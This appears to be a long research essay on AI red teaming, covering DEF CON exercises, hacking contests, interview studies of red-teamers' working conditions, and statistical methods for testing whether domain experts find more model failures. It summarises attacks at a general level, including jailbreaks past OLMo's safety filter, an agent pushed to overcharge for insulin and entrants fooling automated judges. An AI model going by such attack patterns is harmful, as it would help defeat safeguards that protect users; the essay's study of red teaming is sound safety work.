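DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, held public AI red-teaming exercises in 2023 and 2024. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a White House account, called the 2023 exercise the first public event of its kind. *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire, 2023), the organizers' press release, reported that 2,244 people exchanged more than 165,000 messages with the models, about 74 each. The models came from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (OODA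 Loop, 2024) describes a contest styled on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with challenges on false information, privacy and harm to society. A participant could succeed with a single message that drew a forbidden reply.

The 2024 exercise was much more demanding. CSET (2024), a Georgetown University research center that sent people to both events, reports that participants had to document flaws in one model and show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* (Shea-Blymyer, 2024) likewise describes the aim as finding major flaws rather than one-off jailbreaks.

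Participants tested OLMo, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) explain that the organizers deliberately exaggerated the claims in the model's documentation to give participants plenty to disprove. Each report contained prompts, the model's replies and an argument that the replies contradicted the documentation. Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 in prizes.

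A panel of people had to read all 200 reports. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each one to a small peer review, because a report was a scientific argument and its evidence could be weak in many ways. The panel asked whether the flaw mattered, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation. To save time, the judges started with quick checks and sent most reports back at that stage, usually because a participant had given only one example of a weakness that everyone already knew. Even so, CSET reports that the judges worked nonstop all weekend.

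Software logged every prompt and reply, so participants could not hide the times the model had behaved well, and spot checks caught several reports whose arguments did not match their own data. But McGregor and colleagues found automated scoring more confusing than useful. Some outputs were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and others were illegal in one country and ordinary in another.

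Small prizes made the queue worse. Participants had been frustrated that single examples earned nothing, so the panel began paying $50 for interesting ones and kept $500 for systematic flaws. It soon received a great many jailbreaks that people could mass-produce, and by the end of the first day it had stopped paying $50 for them. This frustrated one security engineer who had benefited from the payments. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and went home with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

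While reviewing the submissions, the judges also discovered that the safety filter was more permissive than they had intended, which no individual report had set out to show. When the filter detected a harmful request, it instructed OLMo to refuse but did not block the reply, and OLMo sometimes answered anyway.

An automated attacker could have given the judges at this event thousands of prompts to read, but that would not have reduced their workload. It would have been useful only if it could also test how often each failure occurred and discard duplicates.

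### AI help in an ordinary hacking contest

Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, ran a contest called NeuroGrid in November 2025 that compared teams with and without AI agents. The contest is only an analogy for AI red teaming, since most of its 36 challenges were conventional security puzzles. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, published in March 2026, analyzes the results of 958 human teams and 120 teams of people directing AI agents. Across the whole field, the AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams. The ratio fell to 2.84 among the top 25% of teams, 2.3 among the top 10%, and 1.69 among the top 5%. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

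Some of the decline comes from how Hack The Box calculated the ratio, so it does not by itself show that AI helps beginners most and experts little. More than half of the human teams solved nothing, against about a quarter of the AI-assisted teams. Human teams that signed up out of curiosity and soon left would have lowered the human average, while teams that took the trouble to connect an AI agent were probably more committed. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the rates were 27% for AI-assisted teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of only 1.7.

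The calculation also gives every challenge equal weight. In an invented example with two challenges, AI-assisted teams have solve rates of 50% and 5%, and human teams have solve rates of 40% and 1%. The ratios are 1.25 and 5, which average 3.1, although the AI-assisted teams' overall rate is 1.3 times as high. A few challenges that hardly any human team solved could therefore raise the headline figure a lot.

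The ratio of solve rates cannot be as large among the top teams. If the best human teams solve 60% of the challenges, AI-assisted teams that solve every one would have a ratio of only 1.67. Experts might still benefit considerably from AI, for instance by finishing sooner. Hack The Box reports that the top 5% of AI-assisted teams were about four times as fast as the top human teams. Across the whole field, it reports that AI-assisted teams were 43% faster, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average.

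In a later Hack The Box contest, the strongest teams were also the most likely to bring agents. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that 54 teams had registered agent accounts, including 17 of the top 25. Comparing teams with and without agents in that contest would therefore give the agents credit for their owners' skill. Crucible has the same problem, because the people who knew how to write attack programs may also have been the better attackers.

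### What contests reward

Contest entrants try to satisfy the judge, which they can sometimes do without finding a fault. In one of Zou and colleagues' scenarios, entrants had to make an agent write in French, which its rules forbade. One entrant asked it to repeat a French word that also looks English, enough times to make the output long enough, and the automated judge accepted this. In another, the agent had to knowingly overcharge for insulin, but some entrants won by persuading it that the high price was fair. Entrants could appeal when their attacks failed, eventually to a human judge, but they had no reason to appeal undeserved wins, so errors in their favor were more likely to go uncorrected.

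Prizes also affect which failures participants look for. Zou and colleagues' contest paid for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a model. An entrant trying to get a forbidden discount from the online shop's assistant would have had little reason to notice that it was also recommending a recalled car seat, and would have won no prize for reporting it. But participants can focus on one kind of failure even without set goals. DEF CON participants in 2024 could report almost any failure, since the documentation claimed that OLMo suited all common uses, yet most of them tried to get past its safety filter. McGregor and colleagues connect this with the audience, since people who attend a hacker convention tend to enjoy getting past controls.

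On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its platform with a prompt injection contest that offers $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI are paying for the prizes, and new scenarios appear each week until 2 November. The rules require a person to operate each agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

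Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. Fooling a chatbot took little technical knowledge, and the top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more setup. The community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson says it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep people involved. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid testing, so he has some incentive to describe a shortage. If he is right, a falling success rate in future contests could mean that the models have become more robust or that the best attackers have stopped entering.

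Some of those attackers may have moved to the private contests that Gray Swan runs for AI developers, where vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes work on models without safeguards. If so, the public records leave out some of the most capable attackers and some of the most dangerous failures.

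## What case reports and interviews say people add

A common argument for keeping people in red teaming is that they also notice failures nobody had thought to list. Success rates can't confirm or refute this, because every success rate in the contests and matched tests depends on a goal that somebody wrote down beforehand.

Suppose a couple share an account at the online shop, and the assistant mentions a birthday present to the person who is about to receive it. None of the shop's four scenarios covers this. If a red-teamer who shares an account with her husband reports it and the shop agrees it is a fault, the shop can write a fifth goal. A program can then test for it, perhaps more thoroughly than she could. Her contribution doesn't appear in anyone's success rate, because the goal didn't exist when she reported the fault.

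The evidence for the argument therefore has to come from accounts of particular discoveries and from interviews with people who do the work.

### Failures that nobody had listed

The clearest case is GPT-4o's unprompted imitation of users' voices, which Ahmad and colleagues give as an example of a new risk that red teaming uncovered. Imitation could help a fraudster, but OpenAI also objected for the simpler reason that the assistant is supposed to speak in its preset voices. Most people would notice if the assistant replied in their own voice. A program that judged written transcripts would have missed it, because the words could be ordinary. A program that compared the sound of each reply with the preset voice could have caught it, but somebody had to think of checking. Ahmad and colleagues don't say whether OpenAI had already run automated tests on the voice, or whether those tests would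 have missed the problem.

They also credit red-teamers with finding "visual synonyms", a category of request that got past the defenses of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators against sexually explicit pictures. This is weaker evidence for the argument because OpenAI already prohibited such pictures, and the red-teamers found only a new way to get them. An automated attacker with the same goal might have found it too.

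Some unlisted failures occur without an attack. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of test prompts. One described a model that was asked, in English and in Chinese, whether long phone use would affect the user's eyesight. The English answer warned that it would certainly ruin the user's sight and added a sarcastic remark about going blind. The Chinese answer told the user to stop worrying and carry on. Someone who read only one answer might have thought the chatbot rude or careless, but would not have seen that its advice depended on the user's language. While reading reports about other things, the judges at DEF CON in 2024 likewise discovered that their safety filter was too permissive.

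These accounts show that people sometimes find failures nobody was looking for, and how they do it, but not how often. OpenAI's account would read much the same whether its testers had noticed one of two unlisted faults or one of fifty, because nobody can report a fault that everyone missed. It also omits the hours of testing behind each discovery, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its testing works.

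### Whether a program could propose the goals

Language models can suggest goals too, as in OpenAI's brainstorming method. A model asked to list everything that might go wrong with a talking assistant would probably include voice cloning, which was already a familiar worry. It might leave out accidental voice copying, and even if it didn't, the suggestion could be lost among several hundred others.

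People often choose the risk categories and have a model write prompts for each one. One of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees did this and covered more topics than people could have covered by hand. He also kept some prompts written by people because he thought they were subtler. His method broadened the testing but did not add new risk categories.

Two other interviewees chose their categories at different stages. One set 22 categories before testing began. The other collected conversations in which users had tried to get round a chatbot's rules, then sorted them into six types. Researchers who set categories first can more easily answer their original questions, but they may overlook a harm that fits no category. Sorting afterwards can catch such a harm, but the result depends on the judgment of whoever does the sorting.

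Even without a list, a developer could have a model read every conversation and report anything that seems odd. The model could read far more than people can. One interviewee helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many to hire people to read. But the model may flag thousands of harmless replies, or miss a remark that a particular customer would find insulting. Having people and the model review the same conversations without set goals could show how well the model does. A case report can't show this, because it describes only what either the people or the model found.

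### What employers let red-teamers find

People who work from a fixed list lose much of the advantage claimed for them. *Organization Matters* is based on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, including company staff, outsourced testers, product managers and university researchers. One interviewee, an outside expert on a government project, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Another tested a social media company's comment generator in a team of four. Each member watched for a different set of keywords, and they discussed little besides their own keywords. A program could do most of this work, and a person doing it has little reason to report anything outside the list.

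Timing also limits what people can usefully report. Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began after the software was built, and four said it began just before release. By then, a serious finding may mean expensive changes and a missed launch. One outsourced tester and his colleagues got weather software to produce fake disaster reports, and the leadership thought the results might be entertaining enough to promote the product. The team later found that they could pause the sensors connected to the software. When the attacks exposed a flaw in the basic design, the leadership was furious and ordered the team to stop. Another tester recalled that, on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that they should let the defending team win.

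A manager can ignore a program's findings as easily as a human tester's, but he can't hint to the program to go easy on his colleagues. If human testers mainly contribute findings that don't fit the plan, more is lost when their findings are ignored or softened.

Familiarity with a model can also narrow the search for its faults. One interviewee thought that red-teamers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for faults in that training, where the defenders expected them to look. This is a reason to bring in outsiders, but outside experts may still misjudge the users. Psychologists advised a company building a therapy chatbot on its questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but users often found them confusing or annoying when a chatbot sent them, and the company had to shorten them.

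The researchers found their interviewees through social networks and personal referrals, so the interviews can't show how common these problems are. More than half of the interviewees had done red teaming for less than a year, and nobody else checked the stories about bosses. The interviews do explain how an organization can pay people to look for faults and still fail to learn about them.

Eleven of the 15 red-teamers in the main round of interviews had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Their complaints are about tools from before August 2025, so they are poor evidence about attackers such as GPT-Red.

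One university researcher in the study expected experts to keep a role in what he called the "cold start", when a field has no test data for a program to learn from. Experts from each field would write the first examples and principles, and developers would train automated tools on them. The study didn't test this idea. OpenAI's automated tests for DALL-E 3 began similarly, after testers with open-ended instructions found gaps in the safeguards against misleading pictures and images of self-harm. It remains unclear how many expert examples a program needs, or whether a current model could write equally good ones.

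### Who decides what counts as harmful

If people's advantage is that they recognize harm in context, it matters a great deal who those people are. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees all had computer science backgrounds. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the results apply better to academic research than to testing at a large developer.

Twenty of the 22 thought of red teaming as a search for prompts that make a model fail. They tended to judge their work by how often attacks succeeded and how much of the space of possible prompts they covered. The other two treated it as detecting unacceptable text. Nineteen tested only single messages, which leaves out harms that develop over a conversation.

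Ten interviewees reused other people's datasets and so adopted those people's ideas of harm. One of the ten concentrated on illegal activity because he considered it more serious than fake news about celebrities. That is a reasonable priority, but it will affect any success rate later reported on his data. Another found that a dataset with more than 100 harmful actions mostly contained rewordings of the same few. An interviewee who built a dataset about stigma asked people for examples and read published papers, then kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States.

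Eight of the 22 interviewees used people to evaluate at least some results, and most of the 22 had no particular criteria for choosing evaluators. One described his evaluators as well educated, with graduate degrees and good English. Another hired workers through Mechanical Turk and worried that they would rush. None had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red teaming, although several could see why they might want to. One pointed out that it takes a professional to judge whether instructions for making a poison gas are accurate. Another, who was working abroad, couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law was different at home.

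A study that reports "human evaluation" may have used a few of the researcher's colleagues. They may be good judges of whether a model refused a request, but there is little reason to expect them to notice a harm if recognizing it requires medical knowledge or having grown up in another country.

### What the work does to people

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 South Koreans to test chatbots for a stereotype they had experienced themselves, that people who attend universities outside Seoul are less capable. This stereotype can affect hiring and dating. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express it. Many used their own experiences, including a private tutor who built a test around what older colleagues had said about parents' preferences. The participants made 82 attempts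 and judged 52 of them successful. Because they scored their own work and nobody from outside the group tried the same task, the study can't show how much their experience helped.

The study reports more about how the task affected participants. They rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after the task, and the average rise was 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is a large effect. Negative emotions rose by about as much. Participants also became more conscious of stigma. Their regard for their own group fell by 0.47 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. Their individual self-esteem and positive emotions did not change measurably.

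The study had no comparison group, so some of the rise could come from doing 45 minutes of tiring work while researchers watched. But the researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so the effect could be worse in an exercise that takes anyone who applies. Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. One reported a pounding heart, and others felt ashamed or began to doubt their own futures. Yet 14 of the 20 said the session was too short and were disappointed to stop, and participants described a sense of purpose in protecting other people. Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly reported enjoying their red-teaming task, so the harm probably depends a lot on the subject and on who does the red teaming.

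Red-teamers also have to invent much of the material that upsets them. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) divides the work into playing someone such as a racist or a trafficker, devising that person's plan, and judging what the model produces. Content moderators, who remove harmful posts from websites, mostly do the judging. As red-teamers get better at the job, the material they elicit and see usually gets worse.

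Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that this active part does harm of its own. They draw on the idea of moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people do, or fail to prevent, something they believe is wrong. Much of their evidence is by analogy, such as studies in which American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after the researchers allowed for how much violence the veterans had seen. Typing to a chatbot is very different from killing someone, and a closer comparison is an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real, and a weaker response appeared even when she communicated only by text. The experiment makes distress during red teaming believable, but for evidence that the distress lasts,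 Pendse and colleagues rely mainly on red-teamers' own accounts of nightmares, guilt and intrusive thoughts.

### Insecure work and the loss of skill

The people with the least power in an organization sometimes get the most unpleasant testing. In *Organization Matters*, one red team consisted of four part-time interns. In a government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. An interviewee said that at one e-commerce company, men who were uncomfortable testing for AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the job to women, whom they thought less likely to quit. Most of the interviewees' companies offered no formal psychological support, and one red-teamer said staff had to look after their own mental health.

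Contractors may also lack health insurance to pay for treatment. Nondisclosure agreements make it risky for them to complain in public, and Pendse and colleagues suspect that this secrecy and the stigma of mental illness make reform less likely. The secrecy also makes the harm harder to study, since researchers hear mainly from people who feel free to talk.

Automation could spare people some of this exposure, but Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, warn that it could also leave them with less skill and less control over their work. They base the warning on content moderation, where companies introduced software partly to protect moderators and partly to save money. Moderators then had to work faster, often without more support. Some also had to review many harmless posts the software had wrongly flagged, which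 left less time for the harmful ones. Moderators develop expertise in particular subjects, such as terrorist material, over years of work, and red-teamers may do the same. If easy cases are all automated, beginners might never get the practice they need for the hard ones.

This forecast is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues offer no new data, and red teaming could turn out differently. A program that writes 500 variations of an attack may spare the red-teamer who devised the attack some dull and upsetting work without removing the part of the job that teaches her something. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to track red-teamers' skills over time, with and without automation.

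### Protective measures

Pendse and colleagues borrow most of their proposals from other professions. Actors who play violent characters use routines to separate themselves from the role afterwards, and talk with colleagues about how it felt. Red-teamers could do the same by using a separate account and alias for attacks, and by discussing how the work affects them as well as its technical details. Nondisclosure agreements may allow such conversations even between people at different companies, because they usually protect the details of a weakness and may not cover how someone felt about finding it.

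Conflict photographers try to limit their exposure to distressing pictures. They learn their own warning signs, such as drinking more or missing deadlines, and reduce their exposure when they notice them. Managers of social workers can vary each person's cases to prevent exhaustion, and a red-team leader could likewise rotate the topics each person works on. Pendse and colleagues also suggest a professional body, modeled on the actors' unions, that could bargain for recovery time and help contractors get health insurance.

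Zhang and colleagues propose changing the tools so that trainees start with mild material before moving on to worse, and so that software can turn realistic images into something like drawings, which would let reviewers identify the content without seeing all of it. A drawing might also hide the detail that makes an image harmful, so a developer would need to check how many failures reviewers miss with the drawings.

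Neither group tested its proposals on red-teamers. The professions they borrow from have experience with some of these measures, but unlike actors, who know the script and work with a cast, many red-teamers work alone at home and don't know what the model will produce next.

Kim and colleagues took several steps to protect participants. They warned applicants about the content, screened them for signs of trauma, and let participants stop at any time with full pay. One participant stopped ten minutes early. Researchers trained in counseling watched for distress. After the task, they offered a five-minute breathing exercise and at least five minutes' rest, followed by an interview and a debriefing. Participants could also ask for free counseling for a week afterwards, and none reported lasting distress.

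That is mildly encouraging, but a week is short and people don't always report distress. The study also can't show whether the breathing exercise helped, because participants filled in the second survey before doing it. Measuring its effect would have required another survey afterwards and a second group that rested instead.

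## How to test whether domain knowledge helps

Developers ask doctors to test medical chatbots and security engineers to test coding assistants because they expect expertise to help. An expert may think of realistic failures that other people wouldn't, recognize wrong answers that look right, or better judge how much harm those answers could do.

Someone can have one of these skills without the others. A new parent using the online shop's assistant might ask whether a secondhand car seat is safe for a newborn, but not realize that the answer is wrong. A safety engineer would see the mistake at once, though she might never have asked the question. She might also overrate the danger because she reads crash reports every day.

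A credential proves none of the three. A medical license shows that someone passed exams on treating patients, not on finding faults in chatbots. People with the same job title can also differ widely in experience. *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a paper on making medical language models safer, describes a review by 160 physicians from 14 specialties. Only 10% were chief medical officers, and the rest were residents, more than half of them in their first or second year. Outside her own field, a specialist can also know little more than a layperson.

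Feffer and colleagues list nine manual exercises that used domain experts. The label "domain experts" describes whom the organizers recruited, so finding out whether the recruits' knowledge helped requires a separate test.

### Equal time on the same target

The most direct test is to give experts and non-experts the same target, number of hours and reference material, then compare how many confirmed failures each group finds. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its model of that name, measures a model's robustness by the number of prompts per person per hour that draw a forbidden response. The same measure could be used to compare two groups attacking the same model.

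Experts and non-experts need equal hours, so that experts don't find more just because they worked longer. Both groups also need the same practice with chatbots, or the test may measure familiarity with the software. The judge shouldn't know who found what. Someone may need to rewrite the prompts first, since a doctor's abbreviations would identify her as an expert.

Researchers can't randomly assign people to be doctors, so doctors and other testers will still differ in age, education and how seriously they take the task. One way around this is to have experts test a chatbot both inside and outside their own field. For example, pediatricians and cancer specialists could each test it on infant fevers and on chemotherapy. If each group finds more failures in its own field, diligence and general intelligence are unlikely to be the reason, because the same doctors tested both subjects.

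The published medical exercises did not make this comparison. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an event for 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals. Every table had at least one clinician and one computer scientist. Participants wrote 376 prompts that a doctor might realistically send, and the researchers ran each on three versions of ChatGPT and later on GPT-4o. Of the 1,504 responses, 20.1% were inappropriate, and the rate ranged from 16.5% for GPT-4 to 25.8% for GPT-3.5. Six medical students checked the grading; two read each response, and a third settled disagreements.

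Chang and colleagues observed that people with medical backgrounds contributed clinical situations, including ethically difficult ones, while technical participants knew more about how to push a model to its limits. This is plausible, but the study had no non-expert comparison group, and because the tables mixed medical and technical participants, their contributions can't be separated. The researchers leave to future work the question of whether a clinician's level of expertise affects the results.

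Their examples suggest that medical knowledge was necessary for some findings and not for others. One version of ChatGPT ruled out a type of heart attack because the patient's heart tracing didn't show it. A reviewer pointed out that the signs may only appear on a later tracing, which most laypeople wouldn't know. GPT-3.5 calculated that a pregnancy dated from September 1 would end on November 30, which anyone can see is wrong. GPT-4 drafted a letter for a doctor who planned to tell a man he had brain cancer by leaving the letter in the lobby of the man's office. Someone without medical training could object to that, though it may have taken a clinician to think of the request.

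*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar workshop with 46 participants, 18 of whom had clinical backgrounds. Twelve mixed groups spent about two hours looking for realistic medical questions that drew harmful answers, and found 32. That is about 0.35 per person per hour, but the workshop had no group without clinicians for comparison. The groups didn't record adequate answers, so the results don't show how often the models failed.

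Again, only some of the failures required expertise to recognize. GPT-4o suggested a knee replacement for a patient whose symptoms probably came from sciatica or another condition that the operation wouldn't treat. In another case, a participant uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labeled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o described a great improvement.

When the researchers repeated the 32 prompts two to four months later, many no longer produced the failure, sometimes even on the model that had originally failed. In a comparison of experts and non-experts, the judge should therefore run each reported prompt several times on the same model version the testers used.

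### Failures that only experts find

A second test measures what the developer would have missed without the experts. The organizers collect everyone's confirmed failures, merge the duplicates, and keep only those that neither the non-experts nor an automated attacker found. Removing the overlap matters because a doctor's 30 findings add little if an automated attacker also found 29 of them.

Some of the remaining failures will be due to luck. Suppose a chatbot has 100 possible failures, and two equally skilled groups each have a 30% chance of finding any one of them. Each group will find about 30, and about 21 of those will be missing from the other group's list. The organizers should therefore run a second group of non-experts, as large as the expert group, and count the failures it adds to the first group's list. If the experts add 35 failures and the second lay group adds 21, the difference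 of 14 is a better estimate of what expertise contributed than the full 35.

The automated attacker should be a good one, and the standard in medicine is now high. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that altered medical exam questions until the model under test got them wrong or five rounds had passed. Across 16 models, each tested on questions it had first answered correctly, the median failure rate was 94%. On open-ended health questions, a single alteration made the six best models fail more than 70% of the time. An expert who found only these kinds of failure would add very little.

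However, the program could alter questions in only six ways, all chosen by the researchers, so a doctor could still add something by noticing a different kind of failure. The researchers also needed two physicians to check samples of the altered questions, and the physicians found 86% to 97% of them valid, depending on the method. With the least reliable method, about one altered question in seven was faulty, so the program could have counted a sensible answer as a failure.

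It can also be hard to tell who found a failure. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes automated tests of therapy chatbots on simulated patients. The patients rated a Character.AI chatbot highly but had many bad outcomes with it. One clinician recognized this pattern from early in their career, when clients had liked them but not improved. The automated tests produced the evidence, and the clinician could explain why a well-liked therapist might do harm. Organizers could record separately who proposed each test, who noticed the failure and who confirmed it.

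Experts sometimes supply an automated attacker's starting examples, which makes the comparison unfair to them. For a test of factual errors, Pan and colleagues used 131 prompts from an 80-person exercise like Chang and colleagues'. These prompts had already made older models fail. Excluding everything that a program given experts' examples finds would also exclude some of the experts' own work, so the program used for comparison should start without those examples.

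### Planted faults

The third test measures only whether people can recognize a wrong answer. The organizers take answers that experts have checked, put a known error into some of them, and ask each tester to flag the faulty ones. Everyone sees the same material, so nobody does better by writing cleverer prompts or getting lucky with the replies. Including correct answers helps the organizers catch testers who flag almost everything.

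Suppose the test has 20 faulty and 20 correct answers. A clinician flags 15 of the faulty answers and 3 of the correct ones, while a lay tester flags 8 of the faulty answers and 6 of the correct ones. The table also includes an anxious lay tester who flags most of the answers.

| Tester | Faulty answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
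| Clinician | 15 | 3 | 75% | 15% | 1.71 |
| Lay tester | 8 | 6 | 40% | 30% | 0.27 |
| Anxious lay tester | 18 | 14 | 90% | 70% | 0.76 |

The hit rate is the share of faulty answers that the tester flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that she flags. The sensitivity index, d-prime, combines the two:

d-prime = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For the clinician, *z*(0.75) is 0.67 and *z*(0.15) is −1.04, so d-prime is 1.71. For the lay tester, *z*(0.40) is −0.25 and *z*(0.30) is −0.52, so d-prime is 0.27. A tester who flags faulty and correct answers equally often scores 0. The formula assumes that a tester's suspicion varies from answer to answer, following a normal curve with the same spread for faulty and correct answers. D-prime is then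 the distance between the means of the two curves.

The anxious tester catches more faults than the clinician, but she also flags 14 correct answers, so her d-prime is less than half the clinician's. A developer who looked only at hit rates would hire the anxious tester. If a tester's hit rate or false-alarm rate is exactly 0% or 100%, its *z* is infinite. The usual fix is to add half a flag to the tester's count and one answer to the total before calculating the rate.

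With only forty answers, a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap between the clinician and the first lay tester runs from 0.2 to 2.6, so the clinician is probably better, but it's unclear by how much. The result also applies only to these two people. To learn about clinicians in general, the organizers would need a fair number of testers in each group.

Wrong answers are also less common in real use than in this test. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), physicians rated 888 answers from four public chatbots. Depending on the chatbot, they judged 21.6% to 43.2% of answers problematic and 5% to 13% unsafe. If 50 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, a clinician with the rates in the table would flag about 38 of those 50 and about 143 of the other 950, so roughly one flag in five would be right. For the first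 lay tester, one flag in fifteen would be right.

The study comes fairly close to a pure test of recognition, because its 222 questions came from common web searches and the physicians didn't have to invent any. They also didn't know which chatbot had written each answer. But the study had no planted faults, so it can't show how many errors the physicians missed, and it had no lay group for comparison. The same physician rated all four answers to a given question, which makes the comparison between chatbots fairer but leaves no way to measure how often physicians disagree.

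Physicians could also mark an answer as problematic for leaving something out. Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever, and the chatbot doesn't mention that a feverish baby under three months old needs emergency care. Every sentence in the answer may still be true. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) counts it as a factual error when an answer omits something critical that a competent expert would consider necessary. Experts probably have their largest advantage with omissions, because nothing in the text looks suspicious. A planted-fault test should therefore include some.

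The faulty answers should differ from the correct ones only in their errors. Pan and colleagues tested an automated error detector on 131 faulty and 129 sound items. It had a hit rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of about 20%, which implies a d-prime of about 1.8. But the faulty items came from a red-teaming exercise and the sound ones from a separate collection of near-ideal answers, so the detector may partly have learned to tell the collections apart. Making each faulty item by copying a good answer and changing one fact avoids this problem. No doctors or laypeople took the same test, so we don't know how the detector compares with either.

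Testers may also flag an answer meant to be correct because it contains a real error that nobody planted. Pan and colleagues had a physician recheck these answers to remove such errors. Organizers should also check any of these answers that several testers flag. Planted errors can also be used to test people who review an AI assistant's suggestions.

### Agreement with an expert panel

The fourth test checks whether cheaper judges could replace experts. A panel of experts rates a set of answers, and laypeople and language models rate the same set. The organizers also need to know how often another expert would agree with the panel. If a new doctor agrees with the panel 85% of the time, a model that agrees 84% of the time is doing about as well as can be expected.

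Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two doctors each flag 10 of 100 answers, and five answers are flagged by both. They agree on 90 answers, because both flagged five and neither flagged 85. But two people who each flagged 10% at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

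Pan and colleagues had two physicians check 200 replies for leaks of private medical information. The physicians agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.952), and GPT-4o matched their joint verdict 93.0% of the time. On 197 items from the open-ended health questions, the physicians' kappa was 0.897, and GPT-4.1 matched the final human verdict 95.9% of the time. For these tasks, a developer could probably leave most of the judging to a model and have physicians check a sample.

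But these were fairly easy things to judge. For the open-ended questions, the physicians had discarded any criterion without a clear line between pass and fail. When judging whether an answer contained any kind of factual error, agreement with physicians fell to a kappa of 0.638 for a detector built on GPT models and 0.369 for one built on Claude. The 93.0% for privacy is also less impressive than it looks, because leaks were so common in these tests that a judge that always answered "leak" would often have been right. A simple rule-based program matched the physicians on 81% of the same replies.

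Pan and colleagues' comparison included no laypeople. They might have done well on the privacy replies, since noticing that a message reveals a patient's name and illness doesn't require medical training. If so, a hospital could save its doctors' time for questions about treatment.

### Rating how serious a failure is

Experts and laypeople may agree that an answer is wrong but disagree about how much it matters. Organizers can test this the same way they test agreement on right and wrong, by comparing each person's severity ratings with a panel's, but everyone must rate the same thing.

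*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, Scale AI, 2026) splits the rating into two steps. Graders first decide what the user was asking for, before they read the reply, because a harmless reply makes the request look innocent. They then decide how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to do. A user given an explanation still has to write the code, while one given working code only has to choose a target. The same scanning program is rated medium if the user wanted to check their own code and critical if the user had named a victim.

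In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 prompts written by people. The most permissive model, an open-weight one that anyone can download, gave a forbidden response to 44% of the prompts. Every closed model stayed under 16%, and the two best under 1%. A language model judged the responses. Oathout and colleagues recommend that cybersecurity experts judge what AI coding agents build, which is harder to assess than a single reply.

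This test compared models with each other and had no group of non-experts, so it can't show whether security experts write better attacks or rate them more accurately. Scale sells this kind of testing and has an interest in showing that the work takes skill. It could test rating accuracy by having security engineers and ordinary programmers rate the same conversations, then comparing both sets of ratings with those of a separate expert panel. If the written scoring rules are good enough, the programmers might do nearly as well as the engineers.

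### When experts disagree

Each of these tests needs someone to decide which answers are wrong, and experts often disagree. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) says clinicians' ratings can be inconsistent because medical evidence changes and clinicians lack consensus on some questions. Other disagreements come from vague instructions or tired raters, and clearer instructions and shorter sessions should reduce those.

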